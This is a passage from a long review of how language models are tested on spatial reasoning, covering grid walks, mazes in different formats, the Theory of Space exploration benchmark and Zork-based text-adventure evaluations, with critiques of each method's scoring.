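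A program can generate and check thousands of new layouts. Mirroring a layout is even easier, and testing each house in both orientations can help a designer avoid mistaking a habit of preferring certain positions for a strategy. When Wang and colleagues reflected Minesweeper and Sudoku boards, only the positions of the correct answers changed, but the models' choices among those answers shifted a good deal, while people's choices hardly changed.

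### Telling apart the ways to fail

Even when the houses are solvable and the best score is known, a loss may come from a forgotten message or a misunderstood rule. To find the cause, researchers can run the same houses in several versions that differ in one respect.

A designer can remove the need for memory by showing every earlier message again at each turn, as *LLM-Cave* does. The model always gets a list of the rooms with a breeze, the rooms with a stench and the rooms with neither. It can enter any unexplored room next to one it has visited, so it doesn't have to plan the walk back. *LLM-Cave* also gives the model suggestions about which rooms to explore next, which makes the game easier for reasons unrelated to memory.

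But a model that has all the clues may still lose track of what follows from them. Li, Li and colleagues also had o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, write down at each step where it thought the dangers were, and gave it that guess back on the next turn. Its success rate rose from 65% to 79%, although its input already included all the clues. The same method made little difference with GPT-4o mini, which the researchers attribute to bad early guesses that the model carried forward. A harness that saves a model's conclusions therefore changes what the test measures, and a designer should report scores with and without it.

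The easiest way to test whether a player understands the rules is to ask direct questions before the game starts, such as "Which rooms can you enter from B2?" or "If you get no message in C3, could the key be in B3?" The answer to the second question is yes, and a player who says no may reason flawlessly from a false rule and eliminate the actual layout. Li, Wang and Zhang's questions about the board serve the same purpose, but they tried them only on GPT-3.5, so we can't tell how much of GPT-4's failure was due to misreading. A designer should ask every model in the test such questions.

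A player may be good at drawing conclusions from clues but bad at deciding where to look for them. A passive version of the game can test the first skill separately. In the example house, the designer could give the player the messages from C1, B1 and C2, then ask where the ghost is and where the key could be. The ghost must be in B2, and the key could be in A2, A3 or B3. If a model answers correctly but never goes back from B1 to try C2 when it plays by itself, its problem is exploration rather than inference.

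## Inferring a layout from a finished text

In a passive test, the model reads everything it needs before it gets the question, so a wrong answer can't result from poor exploration. Passive tests are also easy to run at scale, because a program can write thousands of descriptions and mark the answers.

*Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* includes a short item that goes roughly like this. You start next to an apple. You go one step up and find a banana, then one step right and find an orange, then one step down and find a grape. Then you take one step left. What do you find?

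The answer is the apple. The text never describes a step from the grape to the apple, so the reader has to infer it from the layout. The reader could picture the square or track coordinates. If the apple is at (0, 0), the banana is at (0, 1), the orange at (1, 1) and the grape at (1, 0), so a step left from the grape leads back to (0, 0). A reader who always named the first object would also be right here, so a good test needs longer walks that often end away from the starting point.

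Published scores on passive tests range from 0% to 99%. Most of the variation comes from differences in how new the models were, whether they could reason before answering, the format of the text, and what the questions asked.

### Tests from 2023 to 2025

Yamada and colleagues gave GPT-4, in its March 2023 version, walks of eight steps on maps of several shapes. The instructions told the model to answer without any explanation, so it couldn't write out its working. Eighteen people answered ten questions each from the same set. (The researchers had excluded another five who got easy check questions wrong.)

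| Shape of the map | People | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Square grid, 3×3 | 90% | 69% |
| Ring of 12 points | 78% | 22% |
| Triangular grid | 58% | 20% |
| Hexagonal grid | 41% | 5% |

Guessing among the objects on the walk would score about 12.5%. People did better than GPT-4 on every shape, and their scores may be a little low because a misspelt dog breed counted as wrong. Both people and GPT-4 found the square grid easiest and the hexagonal grid hardest. The researchers suggest that square grids are more familiar, from streets and tables, and that honeycombs are hard to describe in words. Turning the square grid by 45 degrees lowered GPT-4's score only from 71% to 66%, so diagonal moves alone don't explain its trouble with hexagons.

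Across 6,100 of GPT-4's answers, each extra step in the walk cut the odds of a correct answer by about 29%, while the size of the map made no difference. The errors look more like losing track of position during the walk than lacking the capacity for a large map.

When GPT-4 answered wrongly on the square grid, it usually named another object from the walk, and it named one next to the correct spot more often than chance would predict. It also favoured objects that came just before or after the right one in the text. These two tendencies are hard to separate because objects that follow each other on a walk are also neighbours on the map.

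Another version of the test distinguishes them better. The text listed all nine objects row by row at the start, so the object directly below another came three places later in the list. GPT-4's errors peaked at three and six places from the correct object, which is one and two rows away on the grid. If GPT-4 had treated the list as a plain list, its errors should have become steadily rarer with distance. It evidently used the two-dimensional structure, but it didn't necessarily have anything like a picture. A program that treats "down" as "three places on" and sometimes miscounts the moves would make the same errors. On the hexagonal grid there was no such pattern, and GPT-4 often named the first object on the path.

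Also in 2023, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 1, on planning in small worlds in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*. In one of these worlds, a lobby has doors to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which has $10 in it. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which has $50. The correct choice is room 2, and a model can choose correctly just by remembering which route led to more money.

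Other questions require combining separate facts, for example when a new door in the lobby opens into a room that leads straight to the $50. The researchers used six layouts and 15 kinds of task, and described the same layouts as rooms, friendships or connected objects. The models seemed competent only on simple layouts where memorising a route was enough. On the others, they planned routes that used nonexistent doors or went round in circles. The tasks come from experiments with people, but those experiments used pictures or videos, and the researchers did not aim to compare the models' scores with people's.

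*MANGO* (2024) uses 53 real text adventures. For each game, the model reads a walkthrough, which is a record of moves and the game's responses. It then answers questions about where a series of moves leads and how to get from one place to another. GPT-4 answered only about half of the route-finding questions correctly, while people made no mistakes on a random sample of questions.

The harder questions involve steps that the walkthrough doesn't contain. In Zork, the walkthrough goes from the Dome Room to the Altar in three steps, and one question is how to get back. The researchers created these steps by reversing recorded ones and checking in the game that they worked. A player can therefore answer even the hard questions with route knowledge, by reversing known steps, without knowing which of two rooms is further north. GPT-4's trouble with them is a more basic failure than lacking a map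 in Tolman's sense. In some of its errors, GPT-4 invented a room or a passage, and the rest of the route was then usually wrong too.

Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, came closer to testing survey knowledge. Their Apple benchmark, SPACE, adapts classic psychology experiments. The model gets a recorded walk through an environment, then must judge the direction and distance of landmarks and pick the correct map out of four. In the text version, each step of the walk is a small grid of characters showing a 2.5-metre square around the walker.

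Guessing among four options scores 25%. On directions in the text version, no model got above 31%, while people scored 67%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at picking the map, with 52%, compared with 67% for people. The same model found target characters in a grid 97% of the time. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also used separate questions to check that models could read the grids. So misreading the input probably doesn't explain the low scores of these models from 2023 and 2024.

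### Reasoning before answering

Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial* is a set of 330 problems about particles on a square board. The text describes where everything starts, then lists between 10 and 200 moves and turns. In a simplified example, a particle faces south and moves backward one step, and the whole board then turns by 180 degrees. A model asked which way the particle now faces should answer north, because turning the board also turns the particle, while moving backward doesn't.

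GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, scored 99%. Among the 2025 models, o3 scored 77%, GPT-5 74% and Claude Opus 4.1 45%. More than half of the 33 models listed scored between 11% and 16%.

Newer models are generally better, but a version of GPT-5 meant for quick chat replies, which doesn't reason at length first, scored only 15%. A model that must answer at once has to keep track of every move internally. If it can write first, it can note the particle's position after each move and read it back before the next. GPT-4 had to answer without writing first in the walks on grids, and its score fell with each step.

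However, reasoning doesn't always help. The reasoning models o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored about 15% on the same list. Snorkel AI counts a problem as failed if a model gives no answer in the required format in ten tries, so formatting may partly explain the low scores.

MentalMap, the benchmark in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), provides clearer evidence of that kind of failure. At its highest level, the model has to write out the contents of a room in a strict computer format. When asked to think step by step first, most models produced valid output less often. For Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, the share of valid output fell from 70% to 7%. An invalid answer may therefore reflect trouble with the format rather than a mistake about where objects are.

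The 99% also depends on the kind of problem Snorkel AI sets. Every fact is in the text, and the model can solve each problem by updating a few coordinates in order. It never has to piece together a layout from incomplete clues, as the player of *Haunted House* does. Updating the coordinates without error for up to 200 actions is still impressive, and the model can use them to answer new questions about relative positions.

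### Changing the point of view

Taylor and Tversky's students could read a description of a place as seen from above and then answer questions from a driver's point of view. Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether models can make the same switch, and both report that this is where models fail.

*SpatialText* includes 485 questions about written descriptions of real rooms. They range from looking up stated facts and locating objects to imagining the room from another position, judging what is visible from a given spot, and planning a path. In one example of the bed-north hallucination, a person is lying on their back with their head to the north. Their left side is to the east, but models tend to say west, apparently because "left" and "west" often go together on maps.

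The researchers conclude that current models cannot do mental rotation, but their scores support this mainly for small models. Seven small models (7 to 12 billion parameters) scored between 31% and 66% on questions about changing perspective. The one large model tested, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 86% on these questions, better than its 75% on ordinary location questions. It did have trouble when the description was written from an observer's viewpoint, answering only 12 of 28 location questions correctly. Some of those descriptions may be ambiguous, and without human scores on the same questions, it's hard to know how many a careful reader could answer.

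MentalMap has human scores, but they are strange. People scored 0% in every language on the fourth level, which tests changes of viewpoint. A typical task is to turn "on your left" into a compass direction, or the reverse. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 32% in English. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 89% on single facts but only 26% at this level.

MentalMap attributes people's low scores to working memory, but its pilot had as few as three people per language. Participants couldn't take notes or draw, skipped questions counted as wrong, and the sample of items was deliberately weighted towards difficult ones. The models' averages cover all the items, so GPT-4o's 32% against people's 0% doesn't mean that it is better at this than people.

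Even under those rules, a score of exactly zero is hard to believe as a measure of ability. Some of the viewpoint questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing should have earned a few points. People also do far better on similar tasks elsewhere. In the text version of SPACE, participants got 75% right when they had to imagine standing at one object, facing a second, and work out where a third would be. The zero probably results largely from skipped questions or from answers that the marking program didn't accept.

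The memory explanation may still be partly right. Asking DeepSeek-V4-Flash to reason step by step raised its viewpoint score in English from 10% to 43%, as expected if writing things down relieves a memory problem. However, the same instruction lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller and older model, by 16 points. The researchers plan to give both people and models a place to take notes. If people still score close to zero with notes, memory isn't the reason for their low scores.

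GPT-4o scored 93% in English on the top level of MentalMap, but that level is a weaker test of a map than it sounds. The model mostly had to write out which object is in or on which piece of furniture, and it could get all of that right without knowing whether the table is left or right of the door.

### The same maze in two formats

*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) reports the most striking effect of format. It tested four models from 2025 on the same mazes, presented both as a list of connections, such as "(0,0) connects to (0,1)", and as a grid of characters with a "#" for each wall and a dot for each open cell. Both formats are text, so neither requires vision. The paper's most prominent figures are Gemini's scores of 80 to 86% on lists and 16 to 34% on grids, but they apply only when the instructions told the model to reason first. The full results for 5×5 mazes, with 50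 mazes in each condition, show a rather different pattern.

| Model | List, answer at once | List, reason first | Drawing, answer at once | Drawing, reason first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 86% | 34% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 78% | 0% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14% | 74% | 16% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32% | 30% | 32% | 32% |

Three of the four models did much better with lists than with drawings, but only when they could reason. When Gemini had to answer at once, it did better with the drawings. The fourth model, GPT-5-mini, did about equally well in all four conditions.

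Reasoning helps with a list because the model can run a breadth-first search. It writes down every cell one step from the start, then every cell two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. Gemini wrote out this kind of search when the researchers asked it about distances in these mazes. With a drawing, the model first has to compare characters on different lines to work out which cells connect.

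The drawing scores are also oddly similar across models. With reasoning, four quite different models all scored between 26% and 34%, and on 7×7 mazes they all scored between 8% and 16%. The models may share a weakness, but the test itself could also have limited their scores, because it counted an answer as correct only if it matched the stored path exactly. A model that found the right way through a drawing but wrote the row before the column, when the marking program expected the opposite order, would have scored zero. The published accuracy figures don't separate that mistake from walking through a wall.

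The researchers also asked four questions in a row about the same maze, with the last identical to the first. Gemini and GPT-5-mini worked out the last answer again, which the researchers read as a failure to build up knowledge of the maze. This seems too strong, since a student who does the same sum twice in an exam may just be careful, and redoing the work didn't make the models less accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead referred back to its earlier analysis, and DeepSeek-Chat mostly just gave the answer.

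### Whether a format effect rules out a map

*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* concludes from the gap between lists and drawings that language models don't develop robust spatial world models. It argues that a mental model of a maze shouldn't depend on how the maze was described, so a language model that solves a maze given as a list but fails when it is given as a drawing must be using tricks that fit one format.

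A model's score depends on how well it reads the input, builds a layout from it, and uses the layout to find a path. A reading error can make the answer wrong even if the model does the other steps perfectly. Suppose a model reads each of the 25 cells in a drawing correctly 96% of the time, and a single misread cell spoils the answer. It will read the whole maze correctly in only 0.96²⁵, or 36%, of cases. If it then solves 86% of the mazes it has read correctly, the rate Gemini achieved with lists, it will score 31% overall. That is close to Gemini's actual 34%, even though the example assumes that the model handles a layout equally well whether it came from a drawing or a list.

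These numbers are only an illustration, but misreading on this scale is plausible, since GPT-3.5 misread Minesweeper cells even more often. The maze researchers asked follow-up questions only about lists, but they could test for misreading by asking, for example, whether there is a wall to the right of a given cell.

Format affects people's performance too. SPACE shows the same bird's-eye view of a walk either as coloured images or as grids of characters. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that people picked the correct map 100% of the time after the images and 67% after the characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with characters, scoring 52% compared with 30% for images. People do have mental maps, so the natural conclusion from their lower score is that grids of characters make it harder to build one.

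The order of a description can affect accuracy even when the words hardly change. When Yamada and colleagues described a 3×3 grid row by row, GPT-4 answered 57% of the questions correctly. When they described the same kind of grid as a path winding back and forth through the rows, it answered 44% correctly. Adding each object's coordinates to the winding path raised the score to 53%. The researchers suggest that coordinates let the model look up a place directly, while the path alone requires it to work out each position. Taylor and Tversky's clear, well-organised texts gave their readers the same kind of help.

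A large gap between formats is still good evidence that an ability is unreliable and that a score in one format is a poor guide to the score in another. The argument from format would be much stronger if researchers showed that the model had read both versions correctly. If it could name every wall in the drawing but not find the way through, yet solved the same maze as a list, misreading would no longer explain the gap. People have passed a similar test in Taylor and Tversky's experiments with two styles of description. A model that failed might still hold a correct layout internally without using it, which only examining its internal activity could reveal.

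A model can score highly on lists without using the layout, because breadth-first search works on any list of connections, whether or not the places fit on a flat surface. The search would work just as well if "(0,0)" and "(0,1)" were replaced with "walrus" and "teapot", although the text would no longer indicate which way is up. Gemini's 86% therefore shows that it can find a path through a network, which is closer to route knowledge than to a cognitive map. Giving it the same mazes with random words in place of the coordinates would show whether it had been using the geometry.

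## Exploring an unknown place step by step

Unlike a model that reads a finished description, a player exploring a house has to decide when they have seen enough. Until then, they need to know which parts of the layout are still uncertain and find moves that will narrow down the possibilities.

In the example house with the ghost in B2, choosing a move can be hard even though the deductions are easy. A player in C2 could find out where the key is by going to B3, but B3 isn't next door. The player would learn nothing new in C1 or C3, the two safe rooms next to C2. A player who looks only one move ahead has no reason to prefer C3, which is on the way to B3, and may wander between quiet rooms even after understanding every clue.

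*Haunted House* ends when the player gets home with the key or meets the ghost, so the player never has to decide when to stop. A fuller test of exploration has to include that decision.

### Three rooms and twelve objects

*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has a model explore a place with no key, ghost or exit. The model stops when it chooses to or after 20 steps, and then answers questions about the place.

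Each scene has three connected rooms, each measuring six by six cells and containing four objects. The player starts at a random spot. It knows the number of rooms and the names of all twelve objects, but not where the objects are or which way they face. It can go to any object in view, turn by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, look, or end the exploration. A look covers a quarter circle in front of the player and stops at the walls, though a player standing in a doorway can see into both rooms. The player can also ask for an object's exact coordinates, which counts as two looks, but the models hardly ever did.

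The test comes in two versions with identical layouts. One shows the model pictures of the rooms. The other describes what is in view in rough terms, such as "front-left" and "near", so the model doesn't have to interpret an image.

Because these terms are rough, a player can see an object without knowing exactly where it is. Suppose you face north and learn that a vase is front-left, at a middle distance. Front-left means between 22.5 and 45 degrees to the left, and a middle distance is more than two cells and at most four. Objects stand only on whole cells, so the vase could be in three places: one cell left and two ahead, two left and two ahead, or two left and three ahead. You then go to a chair that you know is three cells straight ahead, turn left and look again. A vase in the first place would now be front-left and near, one in the second place front-left and at a middle distance,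 and one in the third place straight ahead and near. The second look therefore shows you which place is right, which another look from the starting point could not have done.

Zhang and colleagues wrote two programs that explore by fixed rules. SCOUT turns a full circle where it starts, then does the same in each new room until it has looked around them all, which takes about nine steps. STRATEGIST also starts with a full circle, but then picks the object with the most possible positions left and goes where a look would rule out the most of those positions. It leaves a room only when every object there has a single possible position. In the passive test, a model reads the record of one of these programs, and the researchers can compare its answers with those it gives after exploring for itself.

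There are nine types of question. Five are about what the researchers call route knowledge:

- the direction and distance from one object to another
- where an object would appear to someone standing at a second object
- where an object would appear after a series of moves
- which object the player must be standing at, given a view
- which moves would lead to a given view

The other four are about survey knowledge:

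- the coordinates of every object
- the order in which objects would pass in front of a player who turned a full circle, if the walls were gone
- where an object would appear from given coordinates
- the player's own coordinates, given a view

The split is a little loose, because the answer to the first route question is a compass direction, and Taylor and Tversky used compass directions in their bird's-eye descriptions. Still, the list is much broader than a single question about winning or losing. With three questions of each type in each of 100 scenes, a model answers 2,700 questions per condition.

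### A formula for what the player could know

To measure how much a player has found out, Zhang and colleagues count the positions that each object could still have:

E = 1 − Σ log₂(Cᵢ) / (N log₂ M)

N is the number of objects and M is the number of positions each could have at the start. Cᵢ is the number of positions still possible for object i, given everything the player has observed. The sum runs over all the objects. E is 0 when the player has learned nothing and 1 when every object has only one possible position left.

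For example, a map might have 16 cells and three objects. The player has located the lamp exactly, has narrowed the chair down to four cells, and doesn't know where the vase is. The remaining uncertainty is log₂ 1 + log₂ 4 + log₂ 16 = 0 + 2 + 4 = 6 bits. At the start it was 3 × log₂ 16 = 12 bits, so E = 1 − 6/12 = 0.5.

The map in the real test has 20 × 20 = 400 cells, so each object's position starts with 8.64 bits of uncertainty. A player who locates eight of the twelve objects exactly and learns nothing about the others has an E of 0.67. Narrowing an object's position from 400 cells to 4 removes 77% of its uncertainty, so a player with only rough knowledge can have a high E and still be unable to answer questions that require exact positions.

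A program works out the possible positions from the observations, without using the model's own conclusions. E therefore measures the views a model chose, not what it concluded from them, so a model could reach an E of 1 and still get every question wrong.

The formula also treats each object separately, unlike the count of whole layouts in the haunted house. If a chair is directly beside a table and the pair could stand in any of four places, there are four possible arrangements, or 2 bits of uncertainty. The formula gives 4 bits, 2 for each object. Zhang and colleagues call E a measure of efficiency, but it doesn't include the number of steps, so they plot E at each step.

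On that plot, GPT-5.2 gained a lot of information early on and then slowed down. It ended with less information than Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none of the models matched STRATEGIST.

### Exploring compared with reading a record

The table shows average scores in the text version. The models date from 2025, and the scripted records are STRATEGIST's.

| Player | Steps taken | Score after exploring | Score with a scripted record |
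| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.4 | 72.0% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.5 | 81.5% | 86.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 65.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.1 | 36.8% | 45.6% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 15.0 | 30.6% | 37.4% |
| GLM-4.6V | 14.5 | 16.8% | 23.4% |
| People | 10.8 | 86.7% | not tested |
| People with drawing tools | 12.8 | 99.0% | not tested |

Every model did worse when it had to explore. In the text version, active exploration was the bottleneck only for GPT-5.2, though Zhang and colleagues call it the bottleneck. GPT-5.2 fell 9.6 points short of a perfect score with a complete record and lost another 18.4 when it had to explore. The other models fell further short with a complete record than they dropped by exploring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell 26.4 points short with a complete record and lost only 7.7 more by exploring, so most of its difficulty was in working out the layout from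 what it had read. It also scored lower than GPT-5.2 despite gathering more information.

STRATEGIST's records are thorough, so part of the gap could come from extra information. To check this, the researchers also gave the two best models SCOUT's shorter records. GPT-5.2 then scored 83.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 86.7%. GPT-5.2 scored almost 12 points higher with SCOUT's roughly nine steps than with the 11.4 it chose itself, so it evidently chose worse views or made worse use of them.

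The experiment can't separate those two explanations. A model that explores has to plan its next move while it keeps track of the layout, and this might interfere with its reasoning. Researchers could test this by giving GPT-5.2's own explorations to a fresh copy as finished records. If the copy also scored about 72%, the problem would be the views GPT-5.2 had collected. Psychologists have used similar designs with people, and Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which people who actively explored a space understood it better than those who passively received the same observations. Their own results don't show that the reverse is true of models, because the scripted records contained different and usually better observations than the models collected themselves.

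The researchers also read through the models' explorations. GPT-5.2 tended to head for each new door as soon as it saw it, often leaving the room half explored. It missed objects, returned to places it had already explored, and often stopped early. When it stopped, it had more than eight steps left on average. Gemini 3 Pro was more methodical and usually looked all around before moving on, much as SCOUT does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed no clear pattern.

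Some of the early stopping should be easy to avoid, because the model has the names of all twelve objects and can check them off. But the model can see an object without knowing its exact position. It could check off the vase in the earlier example after the first look, when the vase could still have been in three places. In one exploration that Zhang and colleagues describe, GPT-5.2 stopped once it had found every object. That would be sensible if the task were only to find the objects, but here it leaves some positions uncertain.

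In the text version, adding rooms widened the gap between exploring and reading a record for GPT-5.2 but narrowed it for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2's gap grew from 14.5 points with two rooms to 18.4 with three and 20.5 with four, while Gemini's shrank from 6.1 to 5.0 to 3.5. Gemini's scores still fell in larger places, but they fell more with scripted records than with its own exploration, so larger places are harder to piece together as well as to explore. The researchers report that the gap grows with the number of rooms for both models, but this was true only in the image version.

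The human scores come from three people, who explored five scenes in each version. In text they averaged 86.7%, about five points above Gemini 3 Pro, but with so few people and scenes that lead could easily be luck. They led GPT-5.2 by nearly 15 points, and took about as many steps as it did. In the image version, people scored 96.4%, Gemini 57.3% and GPT-5.2 46.0%, a gap far too big to be luck. This supports Puppart's argument for using text, since a test with pictures would have shown a large human advantage, much of it due to vision.

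When people had to give coordinates for every object in the text version, they scored 66.6%, lower than Gemini (81.0%) and GPT-5.2 (77.9%). With instruments such as protractors and compasses, they scored 100%, so they had evidently collected the information they needed but lacked a precise way to record it. Even without tools, they made no mistakes when naming the object they were standing at or giving the order of objects during a full turn.

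Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to write down their maps as they explored, then moved some of the objects to see whether the models would notice.

### Long text adventures

A scene in *Theory of Space* takes at most 20 steps. Commercial text adventures from the 1980s take hundreds, and the player doesn't know how many rooms there are or what to look for.

*Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (Tsai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to have a chatbot play the text game Zork. A person passed messages between ChatGPT and the game, and gave ChatGPT a list of valid actions at every turn. ChatGPT scored 10 points out of 350, or 15 with reminders of what it had just done. An older program that followed handwritten rules for text games scored 10.3.

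The researchers then gave ChatGPT the first 70 steps of a correct walkthrough and asked where certain moves would lead. It got 75% right for single moves that appeared in the walkthrough, but only 29% for the same moves in reverse. For pairs of moves, the figures were 50% and 10%. Tsai and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT had memorised bits of text and had no model of the place. They were probably right about ChatGPT in 2023, though reversed moves are a slightly unfair test in this game. Gerrits later gave models Zork instructions that included a warning that after you go north, going south won't always take you back. If this was true of any of the reversed moves in the test, a careful reader would have got them wrong too.

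*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on 25 games from Infocom, the company that sold Zork. A model could make up to 500 moves and had the full history of the game in its input, but no notes, map or other tools. It could return to any earlier moment in the game, as people do when they restore a saved game. The researchers counted the necessary stages the model had completed rather than its points.

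Without hints, GPT-5 did best, completing 37.8% of the stages on average, but no model finished a game. When given Infocom's official hint booklets, GPT-5 completed 71.2% of the stages and finished five games. Extending the runs without hints to 800 moves raised its score only to 41.2%, so a shortage of moves wasn't the main problem.

The clearest navigation failure was in the game Wishbringer, where most models struggled to get back down a cliff they had climbed. They only had to reverse the directions they had used on the way up, which were still in their input. A player could do this with route knowledge alone, just as GPT-4 could have answered the questions in *MANGO* by reversing recorded steps, though Phan and colleagues take the failure as a sign that models have a fundamental difficulty in building and using a mental map. A model that fails here either didn't find the right lines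 in a very long transcript or didn't look for them. In Zork, models misremembered where they had left a matchbook, naming the Studio instead of the Atlantis Room, which is also more a failure of memory than of geometry.

### The maze in Zork

According to Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025), a post about the same benchmark, all the leading models struggled in the maze in Zork. The maze is a better test of mapping than the cliff because many of its rooms have the same description. A player who returns to a room gets no sign that they have been there before, whereas participants in the wormhole experiment could recognise the cactus. The passages also bend, so players can't work out their position by counting moves north and south.

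People usually solve such mazes by dropping objects in the rooms. If you drop a coin in one room and a few moves later enter a room with a coin in it, you know you have gone in a circle. In terms of belief states, dropping the coin distinguishes two rooms that would otherwise produce identical messages. *Theory of Space* doesn't include this kind of informative move, because its player can only look around and can't change anything.

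Gerrits recorded a version of Claude Opus 4.5 planning to drop objects as markers in the maze. He considers this redundant, because the model could retrace its steps from the conversation, and doubts that a human player would do it. This seems mistaken, because the conversation contains the moves but doesn't show whether the room after the ninth move is the same as the room after the fourth. The plan was good, but the model carried it out badly. In one game it dropped its lantern as a marker and later walked into a dark area without a light.

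In another of Gerrits's examples, Claude navigated correctly but made no progress because it didn't plan what it would be carrying when it arrived. It was underground and was trying to bring treasures up to a trophy case in the living room. A player can climb the chimney only with a light load, so Claude dropped the treasures, climbed to the kitchen and went west to the living room, where it had nothing to put in the case. It then went back down through a trap door that locks behind the player, which it had already used once.

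### Why Zork scores are weak evidence about mapping

A Zork score depends on navigation but also on many other things, such as fighting a troll or managing a heavy load. In *TextQuests*, booklets with puzzle hints nearly doubled GPT-5's progress, which gives an idea of how much these other things matter. A model that can't solve a puzzle may also never reach the rooms behind it, so even the number of rooms visited depends partly on solving puzzles.

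A test's rules also affect how far models get. Gerrits ended a run when the player died, whereas Phan and colleagues let models return to a point before a mistake. With this option, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 made over 10 percentage points more progress in 500 moves than without it.

High scores are also hard to interpret, because people have published complete walkthroughs and maps of Zork for decades, and models have probably read some of them. One room in the game is so loud that the player can't do anything useful there until they type "echo". Aiken (2026) reports in *zork-bench* that some models type it as soon as they arrive, with no sign of having worked it out. A model could also know from a walkthrough or map that the kitchen is east of the living room.

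A model that has read about the game may not be able to use what it read. When Tsai and colleagues asked ChatGPT to recite the walkthrough, it made up scenes, including a lantern in the mailbox. In Gerrits's maze, Claude wrote in its notes that the maze has a specific solution, but then tried directions one by one. Aiken finds it remarkable that models do so badly at a game whose solution is all over the internet.

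A model's score in Zork doesn't show whether it can map, because prior knowledge can raise the score without any mapping, and puzzles can lower it even if the mapping is perfect.

Affine Layer handles the problem by giving each player the manual and a guide to beating the game, along with a map for those who can read images. In August 2025, OpenAI's o3-pro scored 222 of 350 points under these conditions, and a person with the same materials scored the full 350. This is a reasonable way to make the comparison fairer, but it turns the game into a test of following instructions because players don't have to discover the layout.

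Each model there also had only one run, and results can vary widely between runs. In Entropic Thoughts' *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures*, Gemini 2.5 Flash played the opening of several games six times each, with a short limit on turns. It reached between 0% and 71% of the goals in So Far, but always between 40% and 46% in Lost Pig, which has a more linear beginning and so fewer ways to go wrong. A single run is therefore least reliable in the games with the most room for exploration.

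Aiken's test comes closer to measuring exploration, because it counts the rooms a model finds and varies how much help the model gets. Models play with no map, with a map they draw as they go, or with a full map from the start. In 500 turns, most models found fewer than half of the rooms. They all found rooms at about the same rate when they drew their own maps, but their rates differed widely when they had a full map. Aiken suspects that the full map takes up too much of the input, though he hasn't tested this.

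He also invited people at a programming retreat to play for an hour. Those new to Zork got about as far as most of the models, and Claude Sonnet got further. The event was informal and the models had no such time limit, but the results are a reminder that the game is hard. Gerrits tested no human players, and he acknowledges that his models' average, about 10% of the game completed, might be a reasonable result.

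Aiken's software can also change the facts of the game, for example by turning the jewelled egg in a tree into a pot of gold under a mushroom. This would catch a model that is reciting a memorised walkthrough. A test of mapping would also have to change the connections between the rooms, because a model that remembers the original map could otherwise still use it to navigate.

### A game that models can't have read

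James wrote the ten-room game with the rotating room because models can't have memorised a walkthrough of a new, unpublished game. A crank in one room turns a chamber elsewhere, and the player has to line up the chamber's openings with those of the rooms around it. Earlier models often got the geometry wrong. They matched an opening on the north side of the foyer with one on the north side of the chamber, instead of the one on the south side.

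The harness gives the model a lot of help with exploration. Besides the map and the hypotheses, it includes a diagram of causes that the model can update, as James explains in *Testing Fable 5 on Text Adventure Games*. Before each move, the model also has to consider which action would give it the most information about its hypotheses.

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 became the first model to finish the game with this harness, as James reports in *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*. Claude Fable 5 had worked out the rotating room in two of three attempts but hadn't finished the game. Opus 5 took 76 turns, and a perfect player would need 48.

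The model got through the rotating room by testing guesses that turned out to be wrong. It first guessed that the crank turned the foyer, but when it went to look, nothing had changed. It then guessed that the crank opened a lock in another room. It turned the crank again and went to check the lock, noting that it could recheck the foyer's north side on the same trip. The lock hadn't changed, but the way north was open, and the model corrected its diagram. Good explorers plan one trip to test two ideas, and GPT-5.2 rarely did anything like it in *Theory of Space*.

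This was a single success, and James had adjusted the harness the night before. He checked that the software hadn't leaked the solution, but he didn't test how Opus 5 would do without the map and the required reflection. The harness therefore accounts for some of Opus 5's success in choosing informative moves.

None of these tests includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Theory of Space* would be a good test to repeat with them because a program generates its layouts, so researchers can easily make scenes that no model has seen. Comparing how these models explore with how SCOUT does would also show whether they still choose worse views than a simple script.

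## Finding out what map a model holds

Even without a map of the dangers, the cautious player usually escapes from the plain version of *Haunted House*. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example. In its version of Connect 4, two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the board always makes a legal move until a column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs tall, its move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

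How well a player moves therefore doesn't prove whether it has a map. A player with a perfect map of the house can still lose because it is forced to guess or mistakes which room it is in. So researchers use map probes, which are requests or measurements that reveal the map a model holds, whether or not it wins. They can ask the model to write down its map, check whether its moves are consistent with each other, or examine the activity inside the network.

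### Asking for a written map

In *Theory of Space*, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro explore three rooms with twelve objects and asked for a map after every step. The model had to give coordinates and a facing direction for each object it had seen, with its starting point as the origin. It also wrote a smaller map of what was currently in view.

The correctness of the last map is the average of three scores: how close the objects are to their true positions, how often the direction from one object to another is right, and how many objects face the right way. The position score is

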